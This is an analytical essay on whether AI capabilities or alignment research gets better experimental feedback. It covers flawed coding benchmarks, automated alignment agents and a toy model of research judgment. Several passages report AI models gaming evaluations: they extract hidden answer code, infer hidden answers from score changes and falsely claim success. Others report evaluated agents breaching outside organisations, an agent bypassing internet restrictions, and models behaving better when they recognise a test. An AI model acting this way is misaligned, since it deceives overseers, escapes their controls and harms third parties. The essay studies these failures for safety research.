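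Frontier runs also combine many changes, so it is hard to tell from a good result which change caused it. Anthropic combines scores from many benchmarks into one index of its models' abilities. With Mythos Preview, the index was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the point chosen as the start of the faster trend. To find out whether AI assistance had caused the acceleration, the company had to interview the researchers. It concluded that human research explained the gains it could identify, but most of the evidence for this is confidential.

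### Scores that mislead

An experiment that is easy to run may still measure the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024, became a standard way to compare coding models. Each problem comes from a real bug report. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests, and then a computer runs the tests on that fix. Premise 1 seems like it should hold without qualification for this kind of task.

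OpenAI withdrew its support for the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. For OpenAI's audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems. In one case, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a model could fix the bug and still fail.

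That percentage comes to about 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6 percent. The best reported score was already 80.9 percent, so a large part of the remaining gap was a poor measure of programming ability.

The other fault inflated scores. Models are trained on public code, and the benchmark's problems and solutions come from public projects. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and found that for certain tasks all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. A higher score could therefore mean that a model was better at programming or only that its training data contained more of the answers.

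OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark with 731 public problems. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, had also adopted it for its public dashboard of model abilities. CAIS described it as "a clearer signal" in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best model score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and retracted its recommendation. Reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 of the problems broken, and a separate group of engineers put the number at 249.

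If 200 problems were broken, 72.6 percent of the benchmark was sound, and the best model, which passed 80.3 percent, must have passed at least 56 broken problems. Some of these problems had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. For others, a model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

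Cheating can make a score almost impossible to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR reported three estimates:

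| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

More attempts would narrow the intervals but wouldn't settle which row to use. Treating every cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the problem honestly, and METR can't observe what the model would have done without cheating. METR called none of the estimates robust. It judged the model's abilities from other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied, and from the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR wrote that the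 review changed none of its conclusions.

### How long corrections take

A defender of premise 1 can reply that the outermost loop eventually corrects such errors, because a company that relies on a misleading score will disappoint its customers and lose revenue.

Using a model does correct some errors in judging its abilities within weeks. When Anthropic's staff first worked with Mythos Preview, several of them claimed it had independently made a major research contribution. The company followed up each claim and found the contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or different from what they had thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Daily use was also the main reason Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace its researchers, although the model had passed the top human thresholds on the company's automated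 research tasks.

Other corrections took longer. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after about five months and stopped using SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing it. The mistaken rule for dividing computing power was corrected after about two years. Auditors and other researchers found these problems without waiting for revenue to fall. Revenue would usually be a slower signal, because a company has to finish and release a model before customers can compare it with a rival's.

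The reply is therefore correct that most of these errors are found, but that doesn't show that the feedback is quick. In 18 months, a team may use a faulty score to choose hundreds of experiments. OpenAI also uses coding benchmarks to help decide whether a model is safe to release, so a faulty score could lead to harm before anyone corrects it.

If a team rejects a good method after a small experiment, customer complaints won't reveal the mistake, and probably only a competitor that tries the method at scale will.

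### Which capabilities work fits the premise

| Work | Does premise 1 hold? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Making training code faster | Yes | A run takes minutes, and reviewers can spot cheating in the code |
| Improving a small model's training recipe | Yes | Hundreds of trials are affordable |
| Applying small refinements to a larger model | Mostly | Many gains carry over, but they add up to less than separate tests suggest |
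| Making models better at long programming tasks | Partly | Scores arrive quickly, but flawed tests and cheating distort them |
| Choosing a new architecture | Partly | A small test may show which design is better, but not by how much at full scale |
| Deciding how to spend a frontier computing budget | No | Small tests can favour the wrong plan, and large ones are scarce |
| Finding out why a frontier model improved | No | Many things changed at once |

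How far the premise holds for the field as a whole depends on how much progress comes from each kind of work. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the efficiency gains they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer alone. These claims are compatible because the Transformer had to be discovered only once, and its advantage grew as developers who had adopted it spent more on computing power. Researchers may therefore spend most of their time on problems with good feedback even if a few hard-to-test choices account for most of the gain.

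## Feedback in alignment research, from scored tasks to untestable ones

Premise 2, that much alignment work lacks quick, clear tests, is weakest for faults that researchers can already score.

### Ten faults with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published by Chen Yueh-Han and two co-authors in August 2026, describes the most thorough attempt to use such scores. They set AI agents to repair ten faults in small language models, including sycophancy, power seeking, compliance with jailbreaks, and deception. Deception here meant that a model, when pressured by a user, stated something it knew to be false.

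Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

Each fault had between three and five benchmarks. On each benchmark the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

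share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. The researchers then combined the shares from each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 40 percent but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by fixing only the easiest problems.

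The agents raised the combined score for all ten faults. For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. They also tested these methods with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke the fault in another. The repaired models did better in almost every comparison.

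For seven of the faults, the researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass that idea. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans closed 20 percent.

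This mainly compared researchers who had feedback with researchers who didn't, since the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results. The agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck also raised it, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In a separate comparison, where agents received a score about every half hour, 30 teams that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction.

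### Where the scores stopped helping

The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. But this check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten faults, and by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Some of the repairs may therefore have done damage that the check missed.

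The results also depended on using several benchmarks. When the researchers scored one team on a single benchmark for prompt injection (obeying instructions that someone has hidden in a document the model is processing), its best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0 percent of the gap and widened it by 11.9 percent, respectively. Gains in three larger experiments on jailbreaks also did not carry over.

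Even with several benchmarks, a higher score eventually stopped predicting safer behaviour. For two faults, the researchers took methods from different places in the ranking and ran 100 Petri audits on each. The audits score behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
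| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came between the bottom of the ranking and the middle. On deception, the top-ranked method did no better than the middle-ranked one, and a method with a barely positive score left the model worse than no training. Four methods for each of two faults are too few to show why. Above the middle of the ranking, higher benchmark scores may have stopped indicating safer models, or models this small may already have been about as safe as they could get. If the first explanation is right, the later hours of searching raised scores but improved safety very little.

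A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 attempts became a winning method, but the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In a final experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 percent on an audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the model Anthropic released. The agents used only about 2,400 training examples. This time, however, Petri supplied the score the agents were trying to raise, so it was no longer an independent check. The researchers also did not test whether the repairs would last through a lot of further training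 on other tasks.

### A harder problem with a score

Anthropic had published two related experiments earlier in the year. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported that an automated agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, examined how people could supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

Nobody can yet directly test how well humans could supervise a system smarter than they are. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a model about eight times as large in place of the smarter system. The small model labelled the training examples and made many mistakes. The task was to train the large model on these labels to perform nearly as well as it would have with correct ones. A score of 0 meant that the large model did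 no better than the small one, and 1 meant that it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, while another successful method worked on mathematics but failed on programming. The researchers tried a third method, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they did a poor job of drawing out the large model's own preferences, so the method may still work at that scale.

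The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some kept whichever random starting values happened to do best on the test, and some worked out hidden answers from small changes in their scores. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize against without exploiting flaws in the evaluations. Before agents could proceed by trial and error in the August study, people had to read roughly 25 questions and 25 model responses from every candidate benchmark, decide whether the responses showed the fault, and choose a different benchmark for the final check.

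Premise 2 therefore fails for known faults that several different benchmarks can measure. It still holds for choosing and interpreting the benchmarks, and for faults nobody has seen yet. It may also become true again for some faults that can now be scored. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour. But some faults may appear only when an agent works for days, and observing them reliably would take many such runs. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

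### Models that recognise a test

A safety score is useful only if the model behaves much the same when nobody is testing it. Some models can detect when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In one experimental OpenAI training run, evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2 percent of tests, it will misbehave in 9.8 percent of all tests. If it recognises 20.6 percent, it will misbehave in 7.9 percent. The developers would record an improvement of almost a fifth, although the model's behaviour after release would be the same in both cases.

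Developers can also try to measure a model's awareness that it is being tested. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues had a judge model rate each audit conversation for signs that the model recognised the test, and they rejected any method that made these signs more common. This makes it harder for a method to improve the score without improving behaviour. But the researchers compared each repaired model with the model they started from, so any existing awareness could remain. A judge can also miss awareness that the model doesn't express.

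Handing the research to AI agents could make tests easier for models to recognise. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test under the file name "scheming_test.py", which the model under test can read. A human reviewer would probably notice the file name. But models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an agent might also reveal the test through details no reviewer would think to check.

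What a passed test shows also depends on how developers use the test. If they train a model until it passes, they may have removed the fault or taught the model to hide it. Carlsmith thinks the danger depends on the selection pressure, and that training on a test is very different from holding it back as a check. Even a test that developers hold back will gradually lose value if they discard every model that fails it and keep trying until one passes.

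### Learning from incidents

A real incident is better evidence of how an agent behaves than a test the agent may have recognised. But this evidence arrives slowly, and the incident may harm third parties. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week after the attack ended, and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

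These outcomes settled some questions that tests had left open, such as whether the agents' isolation was good enough, but not why the agents acted as they did. METR investigated the OpenAI case and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers. That interpretation is reasonable, but METR had to infer it from records of the agents' behaviour and reasoning. A developer who accepts it will probably make different changes from one who thinks the agents were after the answers.

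The correction after an incident may also be incomplete. On September 20, another OpenAI agent got around its restrictions during training, and the company said it would pause other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This feedback loop took about two months to complete, and it worked only because OpenAI could still stop the agents.

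A period without serious harm is weaker evidence of an agent's safety than it may seem. An agent that causes serious harm in 3 of every 1,000 runs still has about a 5 percent chance (0.997 to the power of 1,000) of causing none in 1,000 independent runs. For permanent harm, 3 in 1,000 is a very high rate. The calculation also assumes that the agent's situation stays the same, but developers tend to give agents more access as they come to trust them.

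### Mistakes without sabotage

For some conclusions, the only decisive evidence would be a disaster. The most important one in Bowkis and colleagues' argument is what they call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system isn't scheming. They imagine a programme in which one generation of AI agents helps people research and assess the next. If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy the new system, which then helps assess its successor.

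They assume that the first agents are not scheming and that nobody sabotages the research. They also set aside the possibility that researchers fail to find a solution and know they have failed. They worry about a convincing but incorrect assessment that the risk is low.

The assessment requires someone to judge what tests on current models imply about a more capable one. If people tend to misjudge this, agents trained on their ratings will be rewarded for the same errors and learn to make them, and reviewers will tend to approve the result.

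Human scientists make systematic errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Researchers who act on a wrong safety assessment may not get the chance to correct it.

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find than human ones, partly because review and training remove obvious mistakes more effectively than subtle ones. If a batch of research has 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones, 9 of each remain, so the subtle share rises from a tenth to half. Training the agents on the reviewers' approval then makes obvious errors rarer in the next batch but does little to reduce subtle ones. Agents may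 also make mistakes that no human would make and that reviewers don't think to look for, or rely on arguments people can't follow. And they can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

The direct evidence so far is mostly about errors that people caught. When developers gave models impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples, according to figures that Bowkis and colleagues take from the companies' reports. This shows that models will produce work that only looks finished. But a count of known errors can't show how many mistakes get past careful reviewers.

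### How correct papers can add up to a wrong answer

An assessment can also fail even when every piece of research in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence the next system isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the problem. Suppose researchers initially think there is a 20 percent chance that the system is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, each one halves the odds, which end up at 1 to 4,096, or about 0.02 percent.

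Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, none of the ten results is evidence about scheming. The risk is then 0.9 × 0.02 percent plus 0.1 × 20 percent, or about 2 percent. That is roughly 80 times the first answer, even though none of the papers reported anything false. Ten more papers based on the same theory would leave the risk at about 2 percent, but the mistaken calculation would reduce the estimate by another factor of a thousand.

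Anyone who knew about the shared theory could allow for it, so the dangerous dependencies are the ones nobody has noticed. Agents that share weights and training data will tend to share blind spots, and human reviewers have common biases too. Several papers can also depend on one another as a group when no two of them seem related. Using only a few important papers would simplify the calculation, but if an agent chose them, people would have to trust its judgment about which ones mattered.

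### Proposed remedies, and what critics say

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to get reliable work on such questions. Developers could train agents on related tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, but nobody can measure how well it carries over without a way to grade the hard task. They could also use scalable oversight to break a hard question into easier ones, but some of those still need judgment, and existing methods have no good way to combine correlated answers.

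They also suggest several experiments. In one, some agents hide errors in a body of research and others help people look for them, which would show what kinds of mistakes survive review. In another, an agent condenses a large body of research into a few new studies, and the researchers score these by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to read and fewer hidden connections to worry about. But a mistake common to all of the original research would remain, because a good summary would reproduce it.

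One critic, commenting on a summary of the paper, thinks it overstates the risk of false confidence. The critic expects people to know that AI-generated research contains errors, even if they can't say where, and to give it less weight. A million AI-generated papers might then change their minds only as much as a few thousand human ones would. Progress would be slow, and people would stay close to what they already believed.

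Some of that caution seems likely and would help, but it doesn't solve the problem of correlation. In the example above, a reader who halved every paper's weight (in logarithmic terms) but still treated the papers as independent would put the risk at about 0.8 percent, less than half the correct figure of 2 percent. A larger discount could bring the estimate up to 2 percent, but only by luck unless the reader knew how much the papers had in common. Judgment also still matters in the critic's account, since someone who could tell which of the million papers to trust would learn far more from them.

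Another commenter, who works on verifying physical AI systems, thought the untestable part was smaller than the paper suggests. Engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many of them their tests have covered, and search for kinds they missed. This turns many vague worries into ordinary checks. The commenter conceded that it doesn't help with combining correlated evidence, or with systems that behave differently because someone is measuring them.

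A third objection is that the problem may be worse than the paper allows. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts estimated how likely mortgages were to fail together using data from a period when house prices had only gone up. Better arithmetic or more data from the same period would not have fixed their estimates, because they had framed the question wrongly. Automated alignment research could have the same weakness if its agents become very good at answering the questions people give them but never ask whether those are the right questions.

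### Using the testable work to reach the rest

Carlsmith accepts that people are poor at evaluating conceptual research, but he thinks developers may be able to get around this by first automating the alignment research that experiments can check. They could then use a very large amount of this automated research to find out which methods of evaluating AI work are reliable, and apply those methods to questions that experiments can't settle.

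Many of his proposed experiments use questions whose answers the researchers know and the evaluators don't. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to get those results from the model, using various forms of AI help to check its work. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them, or test forecasts of events that happened after a model's training data ends.

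He is aiming only for AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, which would then help with the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build such systems without major conceptual advances, though he grants that whether they are safe enough to use will be partly a conceptual question.

He also doesn't think that being unable to test something directly leaves us with no evidence. Before he hands a knife to a man he knows well, he can be confident that the man won't stab him. A sceptic would have to explain why the new situation is different enough to make the old evidence useless. For AI systems, evaluation awareness may be one such explanation, since a system that recognises tests may have behaved well only because it was being watched.

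One way the plan could fail is that an evaluation method that works where answers are known may not work where they aren't. Carlsmith himself doubts that a large team of untrained workers could evaluate new research in string theory, no matter how the task was divided or how many AI debates they heard. The disappointing trial on Claude Sonnet 4 is a small piece of evidence that a method can lose its advantage even when it is moved from one scored task to another.

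Scheming would be more serious. A scheming system could do good work on experiments whose answers people already know and then mislead them afterwards, or it could hold back its best ideas throughout. Developers might still get testable research from it under very strict checks, but Carlsmith calls this option scary and would rather look for another plan. He also says developers may run out of time if automated capabilities research moves too fast, so he still wants restraint on capabilities.

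Bowkis and colleagues raise a difficulty at the first step, because tasks that look testable often contain untested decisions. An agent that audits a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, invent a scenario and interpret what the model does. If it makes the same poor choice every time, running ten thousand audits will only repeat the mistake, though the results will look like strong evidence.

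Both sides would still run many of the same experiments, including the one with hidden errors. They would need to know whether reviewers who find planted errors also find the ones agents make while trying to do good work. Researchers could test this on finished projects whose answers the agents haven't seen, since the agents' mistakes would be genuine and researchers could compare their work with the correct results.

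## How much judgment adds when tests are cheap, scarce or weak

Premise 4 claims that better judgment helps alignment researchers more than it helps capabilities researchers. That may not follow, even if alignment researchers often lack a test they can trust, because how much judgment helps depends on what is wrong with the tests. Some tests are inaccurate, while others are accurate but so expensive that a team can run them on only a few of its ideas and has to choose which. Capabilities researchers often face this second problem.

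### Choosing one idea out of 100

A toy model helps to separate the two cases. It is an invented illustration, and its numbers don't come from data.

Suppose a team has 100 research ideas and can pursue one. Idea quality is normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from the average, so about two thirds of the ideas fall between −1 and 1. The best of the 100 has an expected quality of about 2.51, but the team can't see quality directly. Someone rates every idea, and the ratings have a correlation of r with true quality, where r ranges from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The team may also test every idea, and the results have a correlation of v with true quality.

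If the ratings and the tests have independent errors, and the team gives each the right weight, its combined estimate has a correlation of R with true quality, where

R² / (1 − R²) = r² / (1 − r²) + v² / (1 − v²)

Each term is a signal-to-noise ratio, and the ratios of independent sources add. If the team pursues the idea with the highest combined estimate, that idea's expected quality is about 2.51 × R.

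Suppose better judgment raises r from 0.2 to 0.4. Someone asked which of two random ideas is better would then be right 63 percent of the time instead of 56 percent.

| Test on every idea | Expected quality at r = 0.2 | Expected quality at r = 0.4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (v = 0.9) | 2.259 | 2.266 | 0.007 |
| Fair (v = 0.6) | 1.54 | 1.64 | 0.10 |
| Weak (v = 0.3) | 0.88 | 1.19 | 0.31 |
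| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The same improvement in judgment is worth more than 40 times as much with the weak test as with the strong one. It adds 0.15 to the sum on the right of the formula. That roughly doubles the weak test's sum of 0.14 but barely changes the strong test's sum of 4.30.

If capabilities teams had strong tests for every idea and alignment teams had weak ones, premise 4 would clearly hold. With the weak test, better judgment would also lower the alignment team's chance of picking a worse-than-average idea from about 18 percent to 9 percent.

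The team could get the same benefit from a better test. If it left judgment at 0.2 and raised v from 0.3 to about 0.45, it would choose as well as it would with the better judge. This example quantifies the reply to premise 3.

### When the team can test only a few ideas

Now suppose the test is perfect, but the team can't run it on all 100 ideas. The team rates every idea, tests the ones with the highest ratings, and pursues the best of those.

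| Ideas the team can test | Expected quality at r = 0.2 | Expected quality at r = 0.4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 50 | 2.38 | 2.46 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 2.13 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With ten tests, better judgment adds nearly as much as it did when the team had only a weak test. The ten highest-rated ideas are better than average by about 0.35 at r = 0.2 and about 0.69 at r = 0.4. Testing then identifies the best of the ten, but it can't recover a good idea that the ratings left out. With one test, better judgment adds as much as it would with no test, because the team learns how good its choice was only after making it.

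This is a serious objection to premise 4. A frontier training run is a fairly direct test of a capabilities idea, but a company can afford very few of them. In the toy model, a team with better judgment gets a slightly better result from five tests (1.89) than a team with worse judgment gets from ten (1.86). So this improvement in judgment helps a capabilities team about as much as doubling its number of large experiments.

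Small experiments weaken the objection, as long as their results carry over to larger models. Suppose the team first runs a small experiment on every idea, then uses the results and the ratings to choose ten ideas for the perfect test. Better judgment then adds only about 0.03 if the small experiments' results have a correlation of 0.6 with quality at full scale, and about 0.14 if the correlation is only 0.3.

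So capabilities teams gain little from judgment when small experiments predict full-scale results well, and much more when they don't. Small experiments mostly do predict well for training recipes and small refinements. Choosing an untried architecture, or deciding how to spend a frontier computing budget, can be closer to the row with one test.

### Research taste in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have made much the same argument about capabilities research. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste*, a post about a benchmark called TastyBench, describes taste as a multiplier on compute efficiency, because a researcher with good taste runs the right experiment and learns more from less computation. It distinguishes strategic taste (choosing the problem) from tactical taste (choosing how to attack it).

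The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built this multiplier into its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). There, research taste also includes learning from the results of experiments. The model multiplies taste by the rate at which a company gets through experiments, and the product determines how fast its software improves:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

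Doubling taste therefore helps as much as doubling throughput. The forecasters also assume diminishing returns to computing power, with an exponent of 0.65, so a company would need at least 2.9 times as much computing power for experiments (2 to the power of 1/0.65) to get the same benefit.

The forecasters give the median researcher a taste of 1. In the December 2025 version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile had a taste of 3.7, meaning that the experiments she chose were worth 3.7 times as much on average. They expect taste to matter more as AI takes over coding, because computing power for experiments then becomes the main limit.

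An AI system with better taste can also help build a more capable system, whose taste is better still. The forecasters asked whether this loop could accelerate without further improvement in coding or extra computing power. With one author's estimates, the loop accelerated in 38 percent of simulations. In the median case it slowed down, with each doubling of research speed taking 20 percent longer than the one before.

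The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed some of these numbers in August. One author raised his median estimate of the multiplier for a top researcher from 3.7 to 4, and the other two put it at 4 and 4.35. The first author also raised his estimate of how quickly AI taste improves as models become more capable, because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5's taste matches that of human experts on the evaluation's tasks, but those tasks have checkable answers.

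An earlier takeoff model treated taste even more like the toy model does. According to *Pseudocode for the model*, an undated and unsigned draft, a team with taste T draws T experiments at random from a pool of 10,000 and runs the one with the highest expected benefit for the time it takes. If quality is normally distributed, the best of two random ideas has an expected quality of 0.56 and the best of four 1.03. When the team relies on judgment alone, the toy model gives similar results, 0.50 at r = 0.2 and 1.00 at r = 0.4, so raising r from 0.2 to 0.4 is roughly like doubling T from two to four.

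None of this is strong evidence about the size of the effect. The forecasters say that only some of their parameters rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Fast progress may not require exceptional taste, either. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a deliberately conservative model in which current growth in computing power and algorithms is enough to automate more than 99 percent of AI research and development by late 2032. Its author suspects that extremely powerful AI would arrive on a medium timescale even without superhuman research taste.

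But better taste could still speed up capabilities researchers even if they can do without it. A defender of premise 4 therefore has to argue that alignment gains more from it, not simply that capabilities research relies on benchmarks and has little use for judgment.

### What the toy model leaves out

The gains in the two tables are in standard deviations of idea quality, and a standard deviation may not be worth the same in both fields. If a few capabilities ideas are enormously valuable and most are worth almost nothing, a gain of 0.27 in capabilities could matter more than a gain of 0.31 in alignment. We can use the toy model to see which kinds of tests make judgment valuable, but not which field gains more in total.

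The calculation also starts with 100 ideas and ignores where they came from. AI systems can easily produce more ideas, which helps most where tests are strong. With 1,000 ideas instead of 100, and judgment still at 0.2, a team with a strong test on every idea gains about 0.66. A team with a weak test gains about 0.26, which is less than it would have gained from the better judge. Having many more plausible ideas is therefore likely to help capabilities teams more than alignment teams, unless alignment teams get better at choosing among them.

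The tables also leave out the harm done by overconfidence. Suppose a team has no test and believes its judgment has a correlation of 0.4 with quality, when the true figure is 0.2. It picks the same idea as a team that knows the true figure, but it expects a quality of 1.00 and gets 0.50. A capabilities team will probably discover the error when it uses the idea, but an alignment team may not find out in time. Knowing how far to trust a judgment is therefore worth more in alignment than the tables show, which supports premise 4.

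The formula also assumes that the judge and the test make independent errors. If the person who rates the ideas also designed the test, the same mistaken theory may affect both the ratings and the test. When the test is weak and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected quality at r = 0.4 falls from 1.19 to 1.03. The gain from better judgment falls only from 0.31 to 0.27, so most of the benefit remains if the team knows about the correlation and allows for it.

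The assumption most likely to reverse the result, if it is wrong, is that r rises equally in both fields. Suppose a training method raises r from 0.2 to 0.4 on capabilities questions, where outcomes are available to learn from, but only to 0.25 on alignment questions. A capabilities team with ten perfect tests still gains 0.27, but an alignment team with a weak test gains 0.06.

### Agents without a score to raise

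The toy model concerns a single choice, but researchers on a real project also have to decide whether an experiment was good enough to reject an idea, and when to start again. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent's paper was graded by one of the original authors, who had spent months on the same problem.

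One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about a type of model that works with tables, and how to detect when new data differ from what it was designed to handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. Both graders still rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

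Both graders thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, so a lack of ideas at the start doesn't explain the failure very well. The agents then rejected these hypotheses after experiments on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, which were too weak to justify rejecting them. Because they started with their most ambitious ideas, they were left with the least interesting ones. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before its original deadline. It then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

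In the toy model's terms, the agents treated a weak test as a strong one. To avoid this, they needed to recognise how little a failed experiment had shown. Better ratings of the initial ideas would not have been enough on their own.

The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, but the criticism didn't help much. In 15 rounds of revision, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human graders later considered most serious, but it listed them among minor complaints, and the agents gave both similar weight. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejects two bad papers may reject everything, so the reviews don't establish that AI systems can recognise good research.

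The same model had done much better when it had a score to raise, as in Chen and colleagues' study of alignment faults. The tasks differed in many other ways, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, but we would expect it if the agents were much worse at judgment than at engineering.

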